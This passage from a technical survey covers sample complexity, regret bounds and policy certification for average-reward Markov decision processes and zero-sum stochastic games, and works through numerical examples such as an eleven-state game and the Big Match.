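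*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (Lee, Bravo and Cominetti, 2025) gives a one-player method that uses neither a discount factor nor a table of estimated probabilities. The method repeatedly applies the undiscounted operator and pulls each result back towards the starting list, with a pull that weakens over time. With exact transition probabilities, after k rounds the operator raises the entries of the list by amounts that differ by at most 4/(k+1) times the span of the difference between the starting list and a solution. With samples, the method needs about SAH²/ε² of them. It stops by itself once the rises are even enough, which happens in finite time with probability 1. Avoiding the discount factor and the table multiplies the number of samples by H, which is ten in the example.

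### When nature is the opponent

A simulator may be slightly wrong. Robust decision problems allow for this by letting nature choose, from a set around the simulated transition probabilities, the ones that harm the player most. With one player, this is a zero-sum game between the player and nature.

Yang, Chen and Chi (2026), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, determine how many samples such a problem takes. In their model nature can move up to a share σ of the probability from some next states to others, separately for each state and action, and every policy must lead to a single recurrent group of states. Let H₀ be the span of the simulated problem and H_σ the span of the robust one. Nature can lower the optimal average reward by at most σH₀. If ε is larger than this, about

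SA · min(H₀, H_σ)/ε²

samples are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithms. If ε is smaller, the requirement rises to

SA · (min(H₀, H_σ) + σH_σ²)/ε².

Suppose there are 20 states and five actions, ε = 0.05, and both spans equal 10. If σ is 0.001, nature can lower the optimum by at most 0.01, and the learner only needs to solve the simulated problem, which takes 4 × 10⁵ samples. If σ is 0.1, the extra term is 10, and the number of samples doubles to 8 × 10⁵. The earlier upper bounds that Yang and colleagues list grow with the square of a robust span and would require at least 4 × 10⁶ samples.

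The variance calculation makes the extra term plausible. It bounds the variances along the path that play follows, and in a robust problem nature's choices determine that path. The sampling noise, however, comes from the simulated probabilities. Moving a share σ of the probability can change the variance of a value with span H by about σH², and the calculation does not bound this change. This mismatch does not arise in an ordinary game, because the learner samples every joint action directly.

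Yang and colleagues also use discounting, applied to either the simulated problem or the robust one. When the spans are unknown, a second version of their procedure uses the data to make this choice and to set γ. Roch, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Model-Free Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis*, instead adapt the anchored iteration of Lee and colleagues. Their main difficulty is that the worst case computed from a few samples is a biased estimate of the true worst case, and they combine samples of several sizes to remove most of the bias. The method needs about SAH²/ε² samples, though the exact power of 1/ε is slightly above 2, and it does not require knowing the span.

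When nature chooses the transition probabilities, the game is no longer zero-sum, even if the rewards are. Roch and Wang explain that the probabilities that are worst for one player need not be worst for the other, so the payoff Player 1 can guarantee may differ from the limit Player 2 can enforce. They prove that stationary equilibria exist if play keeps returning to every state under all policies and all admissible choices by nature, and also under a weaker condition of the same kind. They construct a game with three states and two actions that satisfies no such condition and has no stationary equilibrium. They also show that equilibria of the discounted robust game approximate those of the average-reward one as γ approaches 1.

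The disagreement between the players does not matter if we only want a maximin policy. Player 1 then faces a single opponent who picks both Player 2's actions and nature's probabilities. This opponent is Player 2 with more choices, and the extra choices do not affect any step of the sub-solution argument. So if the robust optimality equation has a solution with span H, a robust discounted policy again loses at most (1−γ)(H + e) per step.

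### Exact optimality can need far more patience

The reduction gives a policy within ε of the best, but finding an exactly optimal one may need a much larger γ. If the reward for staying at the start of the eleven-state game were 0.599999 a step instead of 0.3, the span would still be 6, and γ = 0.9917 would still guarantee a loss of at most 0.05. Staying forever would lose only a millionth per step. But leaving would be optimal in the discounted game only if γ^10 exceeded 0.599999/0.6, which requires γ above 0.99999983. That raises the effective horizon from 120 steps to 6 million.

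*Thresholds for Sensitive Optimality and Blackwell Optimality in Stochastic Games* (Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz, 2025) studies this exact version of the question for turn-based games, and contrasts it with the condition γ ≥ 1 − ε/H, which is enough for ε-optimality with one player. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor sufficiently close to 1, which makes it optimal for the average reward as well. The Blackwell threshold is the γ above which every discounted optimal policy is Blackwell optimal.

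No bound on the threshold can hold for arbitrary rewards, because the values of two policies can be arbitrarily close. Gaubert and colleagues therefore assume that the rewards are integers of absolute value at most W and that all transition probabilities are multiples of 1/M. The ranking of two policies can then change only at a discount factor that is a root of a polynomial with integer coefficients, and results from number theory limit how close such a root can be to 1.

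Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality*, improve these limits by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. For n states, they show that the interest rate (1−γ)/γ is low enough if it is below

1/(4W · M^(n−1) · C),

where C is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1. They also correct one of the 2025 arguments, which relied on a published theorem that omitted a necessary condition. With 11 states, W = 10 and no randomness in the transitions, the formula gives an effective horizon of about 37,000 steps. If the probabilities are multiples of one tenth, it gives 3.7 × 10¹⁴.

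The factor M^(n−1) is unavoidable. In the example of Allamigeon and colleagues, written here with rewards instead of costs, a player can wait, with reward 0, or make an attempt, with reward −(2W − 1). An attempt succeeds only if n − 1 transitions, each with probability 1/M, occur in a row. The player then receives a reward of 1 per step forever. A failed attempt returns the player to the start. With W = 1, M = 10 and n = 11, a discounted player makes the attempt only if the interest rate is below about 10⁻¹⁰.

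This chain is hard for a different reason from the modified eleven-state game. A player who waits forever loses a whole unit of reward per step, so finding even a rough policy requires a γ this close to 1. Success takes more than 10¹⁰ steps on average, and the span is correspondingly large, so the reduction would need a similar γ.

The thresholds are of little help to someone who learns from samples. After N queries per triple, the estimated probabilities are multiples of 1/N, so N replaces M. With 11 states and 1,000 queries per triple, the factor M^(n−1) is 10³⁰. The accuracy of the estimates would also limit how well an exactly optimal policy for the estimated game performs in the true game.

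With simultaneous moves, there may be no threshold. In the version of the Big Match with a 1% chance of return, Player 1's optimal stopping probability keeps changing as γ rises and reaches 1/102 only in the limit, so no policy that is optimal for the discounted game is exactly optimal for the average reward. At γ = 0.9995, though, the loss is only 0.012.

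## Learning against an opponent one does not control

When the learner controls only Player 1, no number of transitions guarantees that it learns a good maximin policy, because Player 2 can prevent it from collecting the data it needs. Under the milder diameter condition, Player 1 can reach every state whatever Player 2 does, but Player 2 can still refuse to play one of its actions, and the learner then never observes that action's effects.

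Suppose we change one transition in the eleven-state game, so that row 1 against column 2 in the good state still pays 0.3 but leads back to the start. The value falls from 0.6 to about 0.373, and Player 1's maximin probability of playing row 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.12. If Player 2 always plays column 1, the two games produce the same data. But the original game's maximin policy guarantees only 0.1 in the changed game, and the changed game's maximin policy guarantees only 0.373 in the original. Every policy guarantees at least 0.15 less than the maximin value in at least one of the two games.

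The usual goal is therefore low regret relative to the value ρ. If Player 2 never plays column 2, the learner can't discover that column's dangers, but it isn't harmed by them either. Against this opponent, the coin toss earns 0.6 a step in both versions of the game, so the learner loses no reward by not knowing which version it is playing.

### UCSG's regret bounds

For online play, UCSG drops the step in which Player 2 picks a response. Player 1 plans as before and must be able to see Player 2's actions. Wei and colleagues prove that with high probability, and up to logarithms, the regret over T steps is at most of order

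- D³S⁵AB + DS√(ABT) under the strict diameter condition;
- (DS²ABT²)^(1/3) under the milder condition.

The bound on regret per step therefore shrinks like 1/√T in the first case and 1/T^(1/3) in the second. With S = 20, AB = 25 and D = 10, the second bound falls below 0.05 per step after 8 × 10⁸ steps. The first bound has a better rate but a much larger constant term. In a game with 20 states, the strict D used in the first bound is at least 19, because some state is occupied at most a twentieth of the time. At D = 20 the constant term is 6.4 × 10¹¹, so the bound is vacuous for any run of fewer steps. The one-player lower bound also grows with √T, so no method can improve on that rate in general.

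### Replacing the opponent after the fact

The proof for the strict condition compares long-run averages, which requires both players to have fixed policies. Player 2 may change its behavior at every step, so Wei and colleagues replace that behavior, in the proof only, with a stationary policy. They construct this policy after a phase ends by averaging, for each state, the mixtures that Player 2 used over all visits to that state during the phase.

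Suppose a phase has 1,000 visits to the good state, and Player 2 plays column 1 on the first 600 and column 2 on the last 400. The stand-in plays column 1 with probability 0.6 on every visit. If Player 1 plays row 1 with probability 0.7 throughout, the expected total is 624 against either Player 2 or the stand-in. The order of Player 2's choices doesn't matter because Player 1's policy is fixed within the phase.

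The stand-in also reproduces the average transition probabilities. Play enters each state as often as it leaves it, apart from the first and last steps of the phase. The observed fractions of time in each state therefore nearly satisfy the stationary distribution equation for Player 1's policy and the stand-in. Under the strict condition, that equation has only one solution, so the average reward in the phase is close to the long-run average reward against the stand-in.

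The rest of the argument follows the proof of the sample bound. In the plausible game that Player 1 picked, its policy earns at least ρ against the stand-in, up to the planning tolerance. In the true game it can earn less only because of errors in the transition probabilities, which reduce its reward by DS√(ABT) in total. If a phase never visits some state, the stand-in has no policy in that state, but such phases last at most about DS²AB steps altogether.

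The large constant term again comes from limiting travel times in the picked game. This term does not arise with a single player, because the bias then has span at most D. If the span were larger, the player could do better by walking from a bad state to a good one. In a game, this argument works only if Player 2 plays a best response, which an arbitrary opponent may not do.

Under the milder condition, some pairs of policies never visit some states, so the equation for the shares may have several solutions. Wei and colleagues therefore divide the run into blocks of n steps, as in their sample bound. This gives an approximation error of DT/n and an estimation error of S√(nABT). The two are equal at n = 200 in the example with 8 × 10⁸ steps. In general, choosing n to balance them gives a total error that grows as T^(2/3).

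### Posterior sampling

Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues avoid the blocks. Their learner starts with a prior distribution over games and updates it after every transition. At the start of each episode it draws one game at random from the current distribution, solves it and plays the resulting maximin policy. An episode ends when the count of some triple has doubled, or when the episode has lasted one step longer than the previous one. The average regret over games drawn from the prior is at most of order

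HS√(ABT)

under the milder condition. The learner has to know the rewards and an upper bound H on the span.

Given the data so far, the true game and the sampled game have the same distribution, so their average values agree in expectation. For the sampled game, the optimality equation implies that the value minus the expected reward is at most the expected change in bias, whatever mixture of actions Player 2 uses. The proof therefore needs no stand-in for Player 2's strategy. Summing the inequality along the actual path cancels most of the biases, leaving at most H per episode plus the errors in the transition probabilities.

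The guarantee bounds only the average regret over the prior, so a game with prior probability 1/1,000 may have a regret a thousand times that average. The guarantee also doesn't cover an opponent who knows the transition probabilities from the start, because the definition of regret fixes Player 2's rule before the game is drawn. That opponent's actions would carry information about the game that the learner's update ignores.

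The blocks can be removed without a prior. UCSG's planner also produces state values with span at most D that satisfy the same kind of inequality in the game UCSG picks. Summing this inequality along the actual path gives UCSG a regret of order DS√(ABT) under the milder condition, with high probability and against any opponent. Wei and colleagues don't state this bound, but it follows from their planning guarantee and their confidence sets.

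### DONQ-learning

Cravic, Gast and Gaujal (2023), in *Decentralized model-free reinforcement learning in stochastic games with average-reward objective*, give a method that stores no transition probabilities. DONQ-learning works in a discounted game with effective horizon N = 1/(1−γ) and keeps one optimistic value for each triple, starting at N. After each step, it moves the value of the triple just played towards

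reward + γ · (value of the next state) + bonus,

where the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. Player 1 then plays the maximin mixture of the matrix of values in the current state. With 20 states and 25 joint actions, the table has 500 entries, while a table of transition counts has 10,000.

Cravic and colleagues assume the milder condition, that the learner knows an upper bound on D, and that it can see the opponent's actions. Discounting adds up to DT/N to the regret, and learning the discounted game adds about D√(SABNT). Choosing N to balance these terms gives an expected regret of order D(SAB)^(1/3)T^(2/3), up to logarithms. Their corollary gives a leading constant of 1, but their theorem yields 13, because the two terms are of the same order.

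The regret bound proved to hold with high probability is only T^(3/4). If a weak opponent rarely plays some column, the values for that column stay near N, so the gap between the value of the column played and its average over the players' mixtures can be as large as 2N. These gaps have mean zero, so they vanish from the expected regret, but in a single run they can add up to about N√T. The learner has to use a shorter horizon to limit them, which increases the discounting error.

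The table compares the three methods under the milder condition for S = 20, AB = 25 and D = H = 10, omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Regret | Kind of guarantee | Steps until the bound is 0.05 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSG, as published | (DS²ABT²)^(1/3) | High probability | 8 × 10⁸ |
| Posterior sampling | HS√(ABT) | Average over a prior | 4 × 10⁸ |
| DONQ-learning | D(SAB)^(1/3)T^(2/3) | Expected | 4 × 10⁹ |

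When the constants and logarithms in their theorems are included, posterior sampling needs about 1.2 × 10¹³ steps and DONQ-learning about 6 × 10¹⁴, so the table is a guide only to growth rates.

### Why low regret does not certify a policy

A weak opponent can make Player 1's regret negative, and Player 1 can then play badly for a long time without violating the regret bound. For example, if Player 1 earns 0.9 a step for a million steps in the good state, the regret is −300,000, and Player 1 could then earn nothing for 500,000 steps before the regret returned to zero.

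Low regret for both players does not ensure that Player 1 has learned a maximin policy. One player's gain relative to ρ is the other's loss, so their regrets always add up to zero. If Player 1 always plays row 1 and Player 2 alternates between the columns, the average reward is 0.6 and neither player has any regret in the long run, but Player 1's policy guarantees only 0.3.

As with the plug-in method, an accurate estimate of the value is not enough to give a safe policy. Bai, Jin and Yu (2020), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play*, control both players in a finite-horizon game and obtain upper and lower estimates that approach the value. To get a safe policy, they have Player 1 replay a random mixture of its past policies, redrawn at each step according to the history. This requires storing the policies from every episode, and the resulting policy isn't stationary.

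### Competing with the best response

A more demanding kind of regret compares the learner with the best fixed policy in hindsight. If both players had low regret in this sense, a random choice among each player's past policies would be close to a maximin policy. But Bai and colleagues show that an algorithm that could guarantee such low regret in polynomial time could also solve learning parity with noise, a problem that cryptographers assume is hard.

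Suppose Player 2 picks its first 100 columns by tossing a coin, then counts how often it played column 1 at certain secret steps. If the count is even, it plays column 1 next, and if odd, column 2, but 10% of the time it does the opposite. In the matrix game with entries 0.9 and 0.3, a Player 1 who knows the secret steps earns 0.84 on average on that last move, instead of 0.6. A few hundred repetitions contain enough information to identify the steps, but there are about 10³⁰ possible sets to check, and nobody knows a fast way to find the right one.

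The construction of Bai and colleagues needs only two states and two actions per player, and it relies on an opponent who remembers the past. Finding a best response to a fixed policy that depends only on the state and the step is an ordinary one-player problem. But achieving low regret remains hard if Player 2 switches between such policies from one episode to the next, even if it chooses them all in advance. Q-FTRL avoids this difficulty by controlling both players and learning one step at a time.

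More computing power would not remove the difficulty. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (2020) proves that over K episodes of T steps, regret against the best policy in hindsight can be of order min(√(2^T · K), K). With 40 steps per episode, it can grow in proportion to K for the first 10¹² episodes. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022) finds that if the learner sees only Player 2's actions, the problem stays intractable even when Player 2 has a limited number of policies. If Player 2 reveals its policies, regret of order √K is possible when either Player 2's set of policies or the set the learner is compared against is small.

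An opponent may also adapt to the learner. Policy regret accounts for this by comparing the learner's reward with what a fixed policy would have earned if Player 2 had reacted to that policy instead. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that keeping policy regret low is also statistically hard in general, and achieves √T policy regret only by restricting how Player 2 may react. These hardness results don't apply to regret against the value of the game, which doesn't require the learner to exploit Player 2.

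### Two independent learners

The prospects are better if Player 2 is another learner following the same rule. The two need not communicate, and each may see only the states, its own actions and its own payoffs. Research on this setting mostly concerns discounted games and evaluates the players' current policies as well as their average policies.

In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023), Zaiwei Chen, Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues have each player estimate the payoffs of its own actions and gradually move its policy towards a target that gives each action a probability proportional to exp(q/τ), where q is the action's estimated payoff. After many such steps, the players update their state values and begin again. Getting within ε of equilibrium requires τ to be of order ε, but then the players hardly ever try actions with low estimated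 payoffs. In a matrix game with five actions and τ = 0.1, the guaranteed minimum probability of an action is about one in two billion. The sample bound is therefore exponential in 1/ε.

In *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024), the same group mixes in a uniformly random action with probability τ. Each of the five actions then has probability at least 0.02, and the bound falls to order 1/ε⁸. The theorem assumes only that some pair of policies keeps visiting every state without a fixed period, and the eleven-state game meets this condition. Zhang, who cites the work under a different title, lists a much stronger condition that must hold for all pairs of policies. The stronger condition seems safer to assume, because when Player 1 is close to the maximin policy in the eleven-state game, it returns to the start only through random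 exploration, so samples from the start become rarer as τ shrinks.

Zhang's method from October 2026 needs a number of steps of order 1/ε⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as many steps instead of 256. Earlier methods updated the state values with the same noisy averages that defined the matrix games the players were learning. Zhang's method uses a separate, fast average to track what the values should be. It holds the values fixed until play has visited every state, then moves them only by a limited amount. A penalty on small probabilities keeps the players exploring, and fades more slowly when the values lag behind. A lower bound for matrix games with the same feedback has the same rate, so there may be little room for improvement.

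Zhang's guarantee holds at all steps simultaneously. It requires the strict diameter condition, but the players need not know the bound L on travel times. Learning from so little information takes many steps. For 20 states, five actions each, γ = 0.9, L = 20 and a total error of 1, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁴ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, compared with 5 × 10⁵ simulator calls for the plug-in method.

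The guarantee also depends on Player 2 following the same rule. Zhang proves that if Player 2's policy instead converges to some other stationary policy, Player 1 approaches a best response to that policy, which need not be close to maximin.

Independent learning is even harder outside zero-sum games. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) shows, under a complexity assumption, that no polynomial-time method finds even a weaker kind of equilibrium to high accuracy. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin, 2026) proves that one payoff-based method converges to an approximate equilibrium both in zero-sum games and in games where all players have the same interests.

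Much less is known about independent learners with average reward. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) covers games in which each player has a separate state that only that player's actions influence, although the players do affect each other's rewards. It also assumes that the effect of the starting state fades quickly. Player 2 does not influence the transitions in the eleven-state game either, but if Player 1 stays at the start, the effect of the starting state never fades.

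For general zero-sum games that meet the strict condition, one can combine Zhang's theorem with the discounted reduction. With the same discount factor and total error as for the plug-in method, this gives a stationary policy that loses at most ε per step, after a number of steps of order

(A + B)⁴(L + 1)H⁵/ε⁹.

This is polynomial, but for A = B = 5, L = 20, H = 10 and ε = 0.05 it comes to about 10²² steps, even without the factor of 512 from the substitution.

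## Judging whether the learned policy is good enough

To judge a learned policy, we hold it fixed and solve the one-player problem that Player 2 then faces. The solution is the lowest average reward Player 2 can force, which is what the policy guarantees. We then compare this guarantee with an upper bound on the value of the game.

### The best-response test

Suppose a learner in the eleven-state game always begins in the start state. In the good state, it plays row 1 with probability 0.55 and row 2 with probability 0.45. This earns 0.63 a step against column 1 and 0.57 against column 2. Player 2's best response is column 2, so the policy is 0.03 short of the value of 0.6. Testing the policy only against column 1 would not reveal this shortfall, because 0.63 is above the value.

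*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) gives the correction to add when a policy is tested against a limited pool of opponents. The correction is how much more damage the best response outside the pool does than the best one inside it. If the pool contains only column 1, it is 0.06. Even a pool with all the actions of some equilibrium can be too small, because the best response to a flawed policy may be an action that no equilibrium uses.

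Checking each state separately is also not enough, because it misses later losses that only the full one-player problem includes. Suppose Player 1 plays the three rows in the good state with probabilities 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01. The immediate reward is then at least 0.601 against either column, slightly more than with the coin toss. But row 3 comes up once in 100 visits on average, and each time it is followed by ten steps without reward. If Player 2 always plays column 2, Player 1 earns an average of 60.1 every 110 steps, or 0.546 a step.

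The most that Player 1 can earn against a fixed policy for Player 2 is an upper bound on the value. If Player 2 tosses a fair coin between the columns, the bound is 0.6. If Player 2 plays column 1 with probability 0.52, Player 1 can earn 0.612 with row 1. The gap between 0.612 and the guarantee of 0.57 is 0.042, of which 0.03 is Player 1's shortfall and 0.012 is Player 2's. Researchers call this difference the duality gap, and *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) calls it the Nash gap. A large gap may be due entirely to Player 2's policy. If Player 2 always plays column 1, Player 1 can earn 0.9, so even a perfect policy for Player 1 would have a gap of 0.3.

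The upper bound matters most when Player 1 is too cautious. If Player 1 stays at the start forever, it earns 0.3 against every opponent, so testing it against different opponents reveals no weakness. The policy looks bad only when its 0.3 is compared with the upper bound of 0.6.

Playing some trial games is not a reliable substitute for solving the opponent's problem. Tuynman and colleagues show that for any number N there is a one-player problem in which a poor policy earns more than the best one for at least N steps, so the poor policy would look better in a shorter trial.

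### Bracketing the loss without knowing the game

A learner who doesn't know the transition probabilities can run the test on all the games that its data have not ruled out. If the true game is among them, their highest value is an upper bound on ρ, and the learned policy's lowest worst-case payoff across them is a lower bound on its guarantee. The guarantee is then below ρ by at most the difference between these bounds, and the learner can stop once this difference is below ε.

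UCSG already computes such a bracket in every phase. For a phase that begins at step t, the policy's loss is at most U − L + 2/√t, where U is the policy's result in the game that Player 1 picked and L is its result in the game that Player 2 picked. If U = 0.62, L = 0.58 and t = 1,000,000, the loss is at most 0.042.

In Wei and colleagues' method, the learner returns the policy from the phase with the smallest bound. This need not be the last phase, since a new policy may rely on triples that the learner has hardly tried. Under the strict diameter condition, they prove a limit on the number of steps in phases where the computed bound exceeds ε. A run longer than that limit therefore contains a phase whose bound is at most ε, and the learner can identify it. Nash-VI, the finite-horizon method in *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020), similarly returns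 the policy from the episode with the smallest gap between its upper and lower estimates of the value.

The learner can also stop early, as soon as a bound falls below ε. With probability at least 1−δ, the true game is plausible in all phases at once, so the bound is valid whichever phase the learner stops in. The learner doesn't need to know D or the constants in the theorems. It can also compare the best lower bound so far with the best upper bound so far, even if they come from different phases. Zurek and Chen point this out for a one-player rule, and the same reasoning applies here.

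Bracketing does not depend on UCSG's way of collecting data. Tuynman and colleagues give a one-player stopping rule that is valid for any sampling method, and it extends to games by a short argument. Take any list v of state values. For each triple, find the lowest and the highest expected v of the next state that the data allow, and call these P₋v and P₊v. If Player 1 uses the optimal mixtures for the matrices r + P₋v, the usual cancelling argument gives

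min(val{r + P₋v} − v) ≤ guarantee ≤ ρ ≤ max(val{r + P₊v} − v),

where the minimum and maximum are over states. A poor choice of v makes the bracket wide, but not wrong.

In the eleven-state game, one sample of each triple reproduces the game exactly, so the plug-in policy is optimal from then on, but the learner needs far more data to know this. At δ = 0.05, the confidence sets of Tuynman and colleagues still allow a 0.9% chance of a different next state after 10,000 identical observations of a triple. A move from the good state to the start would lower the bias by 6, and a jump from the start to the good state instead of road 1 would raise it by 5.4. The bracket therefore runs from about 0.549 to 0.646. Narrowing it to a width of 0.05 takes about 21,400 samples of each triple, or 1.4 million in all.

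This kind of stopping rule may never be met. The bracket stays too wide if Player 2 never plays column 2, and also in the Big Match, where no stationary policy guarantees a payoff near the value. In both cases the learner has no policy it can certify, so it is right to continue or give up.

### Testing on new samples

A learner with a simulator can test a finished policy on new data. For each query, it picks a state and a column and draws Player 1's row from the policy. It therefore has to sample only SB state-column pairs instead of SAB state-row-column triples, and the new samples are independent of the errors that affected the policy.

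Zurek and Chen's one-player rule in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL* suits this test. In each round, it doubles the number n of samples per state-action pair and tries discount factors with effective horizons between √n and n. It computes an upper and a lower bound on the optimal average reward for each discount factor, and stops when the two bounds for one of them are within ε of each other. Up to logarithms, this takes about H/ε² samples per pair, where H is the span of the opponent's problem, and the tester need not know H. The opponent must be able to move between all states except those that play eventually leaves permanently. This condition holds in the eleven-state game when Player 1 tosses the coin, because play eventually leaves every state except the good one.

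Testing Player 2's policy in the same way provides the upper bound on the value. Both tests together take about

S(A + B)H/ε²

samples, or 8 × 10⁵ for 20 states, five actions each, spans of 10 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. The plug-in rate for learning the policy was 2 × 10⁶ for the same numbers. As *Virtual Double Oracle* notes, the errors of the two tests add up, so the duality gap is known only to within 2ε, or 0.1 here.

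### A stopping rule based on the worst-known triple

He and Parker (2026), in *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, use a simpler rule for games that last T steps and need not be zero-sum. Let η be the largest total error in the next-state probabilities of any triple, and let R be the largest reward. After t steps, the chances of being in each state are off by at most tη in total. Adding this up over the game shows that the total reward under any pair of policies is off by at most

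½ · R · T² · η.

The learner replaces η with an upper bound computed from its data and stops when the result is at most ε/4. It then looks for a pair of policies that is an approximate equilibrium in every plausible game. The factor is 4 because a player's gain from switching policies is the difference between two values, each of which can differ by twice the error between the true game and another plausible one.

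He and Parker assume that the learner controls both players, knows the rewards, knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities, and has some chance of reaching every relevant triple. Knowing the possible transitions can be a big advantage. In the eleven-state game, each triple has only one possible next state, so the learner would have nothing left to learn.

The rule also covers games without a fixed length in which the players can guarantee reaching a target. For these games, an effective horizon of at most S/p replaces T, where S is the number of states and p is the smallest chance of reaching the target within S steps. With 20 states and p = 0.1, the effective horizon is at most 200 steps. The theory does not cover average reward.

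Because the rule depends on the worst-known triple, a single rare triple can delay stopping even if no sensible policy uses it. UCSG's bracket depends only on the triples that its chosen policies use. He and Parker's bound on the number of sampled games grows with T⁴. In one of their experiments, with four states, four joint actions, three steps and ε = 0.2, the learner played 5.9 million games before stopping. By then its value estimate was off by only 0.005, so it could probably have stopped much earlier.

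### Common mistakes and their signs

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Discount factor too low | The policy changes as γ rises |
| No stationary solution | The probability of some action keeps shrinking in step with 1−γ |
| Span or diameter guessed too low | The state values differ by more than the guess allows |
| Value iteration in a periodic game | The rises keep moving from state to state and never even out |
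| Step-dependent policy reported as stationary | The mixture in a state depends on the number of steps left |
| Total error reported as error per step | The error exceeds 1, or grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ) |

In the eleven-state game, raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.95 makes Player 1 switch from staying to setting out. But a policy that stays the same as γ rises may still be wrong. If the road took 1,000 steps, Player 1 would stay at the start at γ = 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999, and lose half the reward in each case. A change may also be harmless, if the two policies are almost equally good. The bracket works in both cases because it measures the loss directly.

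The probability of an action can also shrink harmlessly. He and Parker test their method on Hide-or-Run, a game by De Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman in which Player 1 hides and tries to run home while Player 2 holds a single snowball. Player 1 loses by running just as Player 2 throws, but gets home safely if Player 2 throws too early or waits while Player 1 runs. If Player 1 runs with a small probability x > 0 at each step, they get home with probability at least 1−x. A smaller x improves this guarantee, but if x is 0, Player 2 can wait forever and Player 1 never gets home. So Player 1 has no optimal policy, but they do have stationary policies as close to optimal as they like. He and Parker's learner returned a policy that hides with probability 0.999.

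If Player 1 receives a reward of 1 per step once home, this becomes an average-reward game. The table compares it with the Big Match, with and without a 1% chance of return. It lists the probability of stopping or running in the optimal discounted policy, and the long-run average reward guaranteed by the policy for γ = 0.999.

| Game | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Guarantee | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
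| Big Match | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Big Match with return | 0.097 | 0.019 | 0.011 | 0.476 | 0.5 |
| Hide-or-Run | 0.24 | 0.091 | 0.031 | 0.969 | 1 |

In Hide-or-Run, Player 1's probability of running shrinks only in proportion to the square root of 1−γ. At γ = 0.999, Player 1 runs after about 33 steps on average, well within the effective horizon of 1,000, so the discounted total reflects the outcome. In the Big Match, Player 1 stops after about 1,000 steps, when the consequences count for little in the discounted total. With a chance of return, the probability also falls quickly at first but then levels off near 0.01, so two discount factors are too few to recognize the pattern.

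**Span and diameter.** In the eleven-state game at γ = 0.9, the discounted values of the states differ by up to 3.68. This exceeds 2H for a guessed span of H = 1 and D for a guessed diameter of D = 3, so both guesses are too low. The learner can't always estimate the span first, because Tuynman and colleagues prove that no number of samples depending only on S, A, H and the desired accuracy is enough to do so, even with a simulator. In their example, two policies earn almost the same average reward. The span is ½ if one is slightly better, and can be in the hundreds if the other is. Finding out which is better can take arbitrarily many samples, although either policy would be good enough. A bracket on the loss doesn't require knowing which is better.

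A similar problem arises when the goal is to reach a target, however long it takes. Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis (2026), in *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives*, assume a known upper limit on a measure of the expected time to the target and use it to cut the game to a finite horizon. Without prior knowledge of this kind, no bound on the number of samples is possible, even for one player. If the limit is too low, the shortened game may end before a good policy has reached the target. A rise in the estimated value when the learner lengthens the horizon suggests that the limit was too low.

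If Player 1 always sets out and always plays row 3, play cycles through 11 states and the average reward is 1/11. Testing this policy by value iteration without the aperiodicity transform never brings the lower and upper bounds on that average closer than 0 and 1.

Stopping when the values barely change is another mistake. Suppose a player tries to reach a target and succeeds with probability 0.001 at each step. The probability of eventually succeeding is 1, but value iteration from 0 gives 0.001 after the first round, and a program that stops at changes below 0.01 would report that value. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, warn that even the most widely used model checkers, which are programs that verify properties of such systems, could return arbitrarily wrong results because they lacked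 a sound stopping test. They provide the first such tests for stochastic games with total or average reward. Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger (2025), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games*, do the same for games with simultaneous moves in which a player tries to reach or avoid certain states.

**Step-dependent policies.** The tables in a T-step plan can differ greatly in quality. In the eleven-state game with T = 25, Player 1 earns 0.6 a step by always using the first step's table, but only 0.3 a step from the start by always using the last step's table. Anyone who reports a stationary policy should therefore say which table it uses and test that one.

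The test must let Player 2 respond to everything the policy depends on. Against a step-dependent policy, Player 2 needs to keep track of the step, so Player 2's problem has ST states instead of S. The policies that Bai and colleagues construct also depend on past actions, so Player 2's best response may depend on the history too. A test that lets Player 2 respond only to the current state would overestimate what such a policy guarantees.
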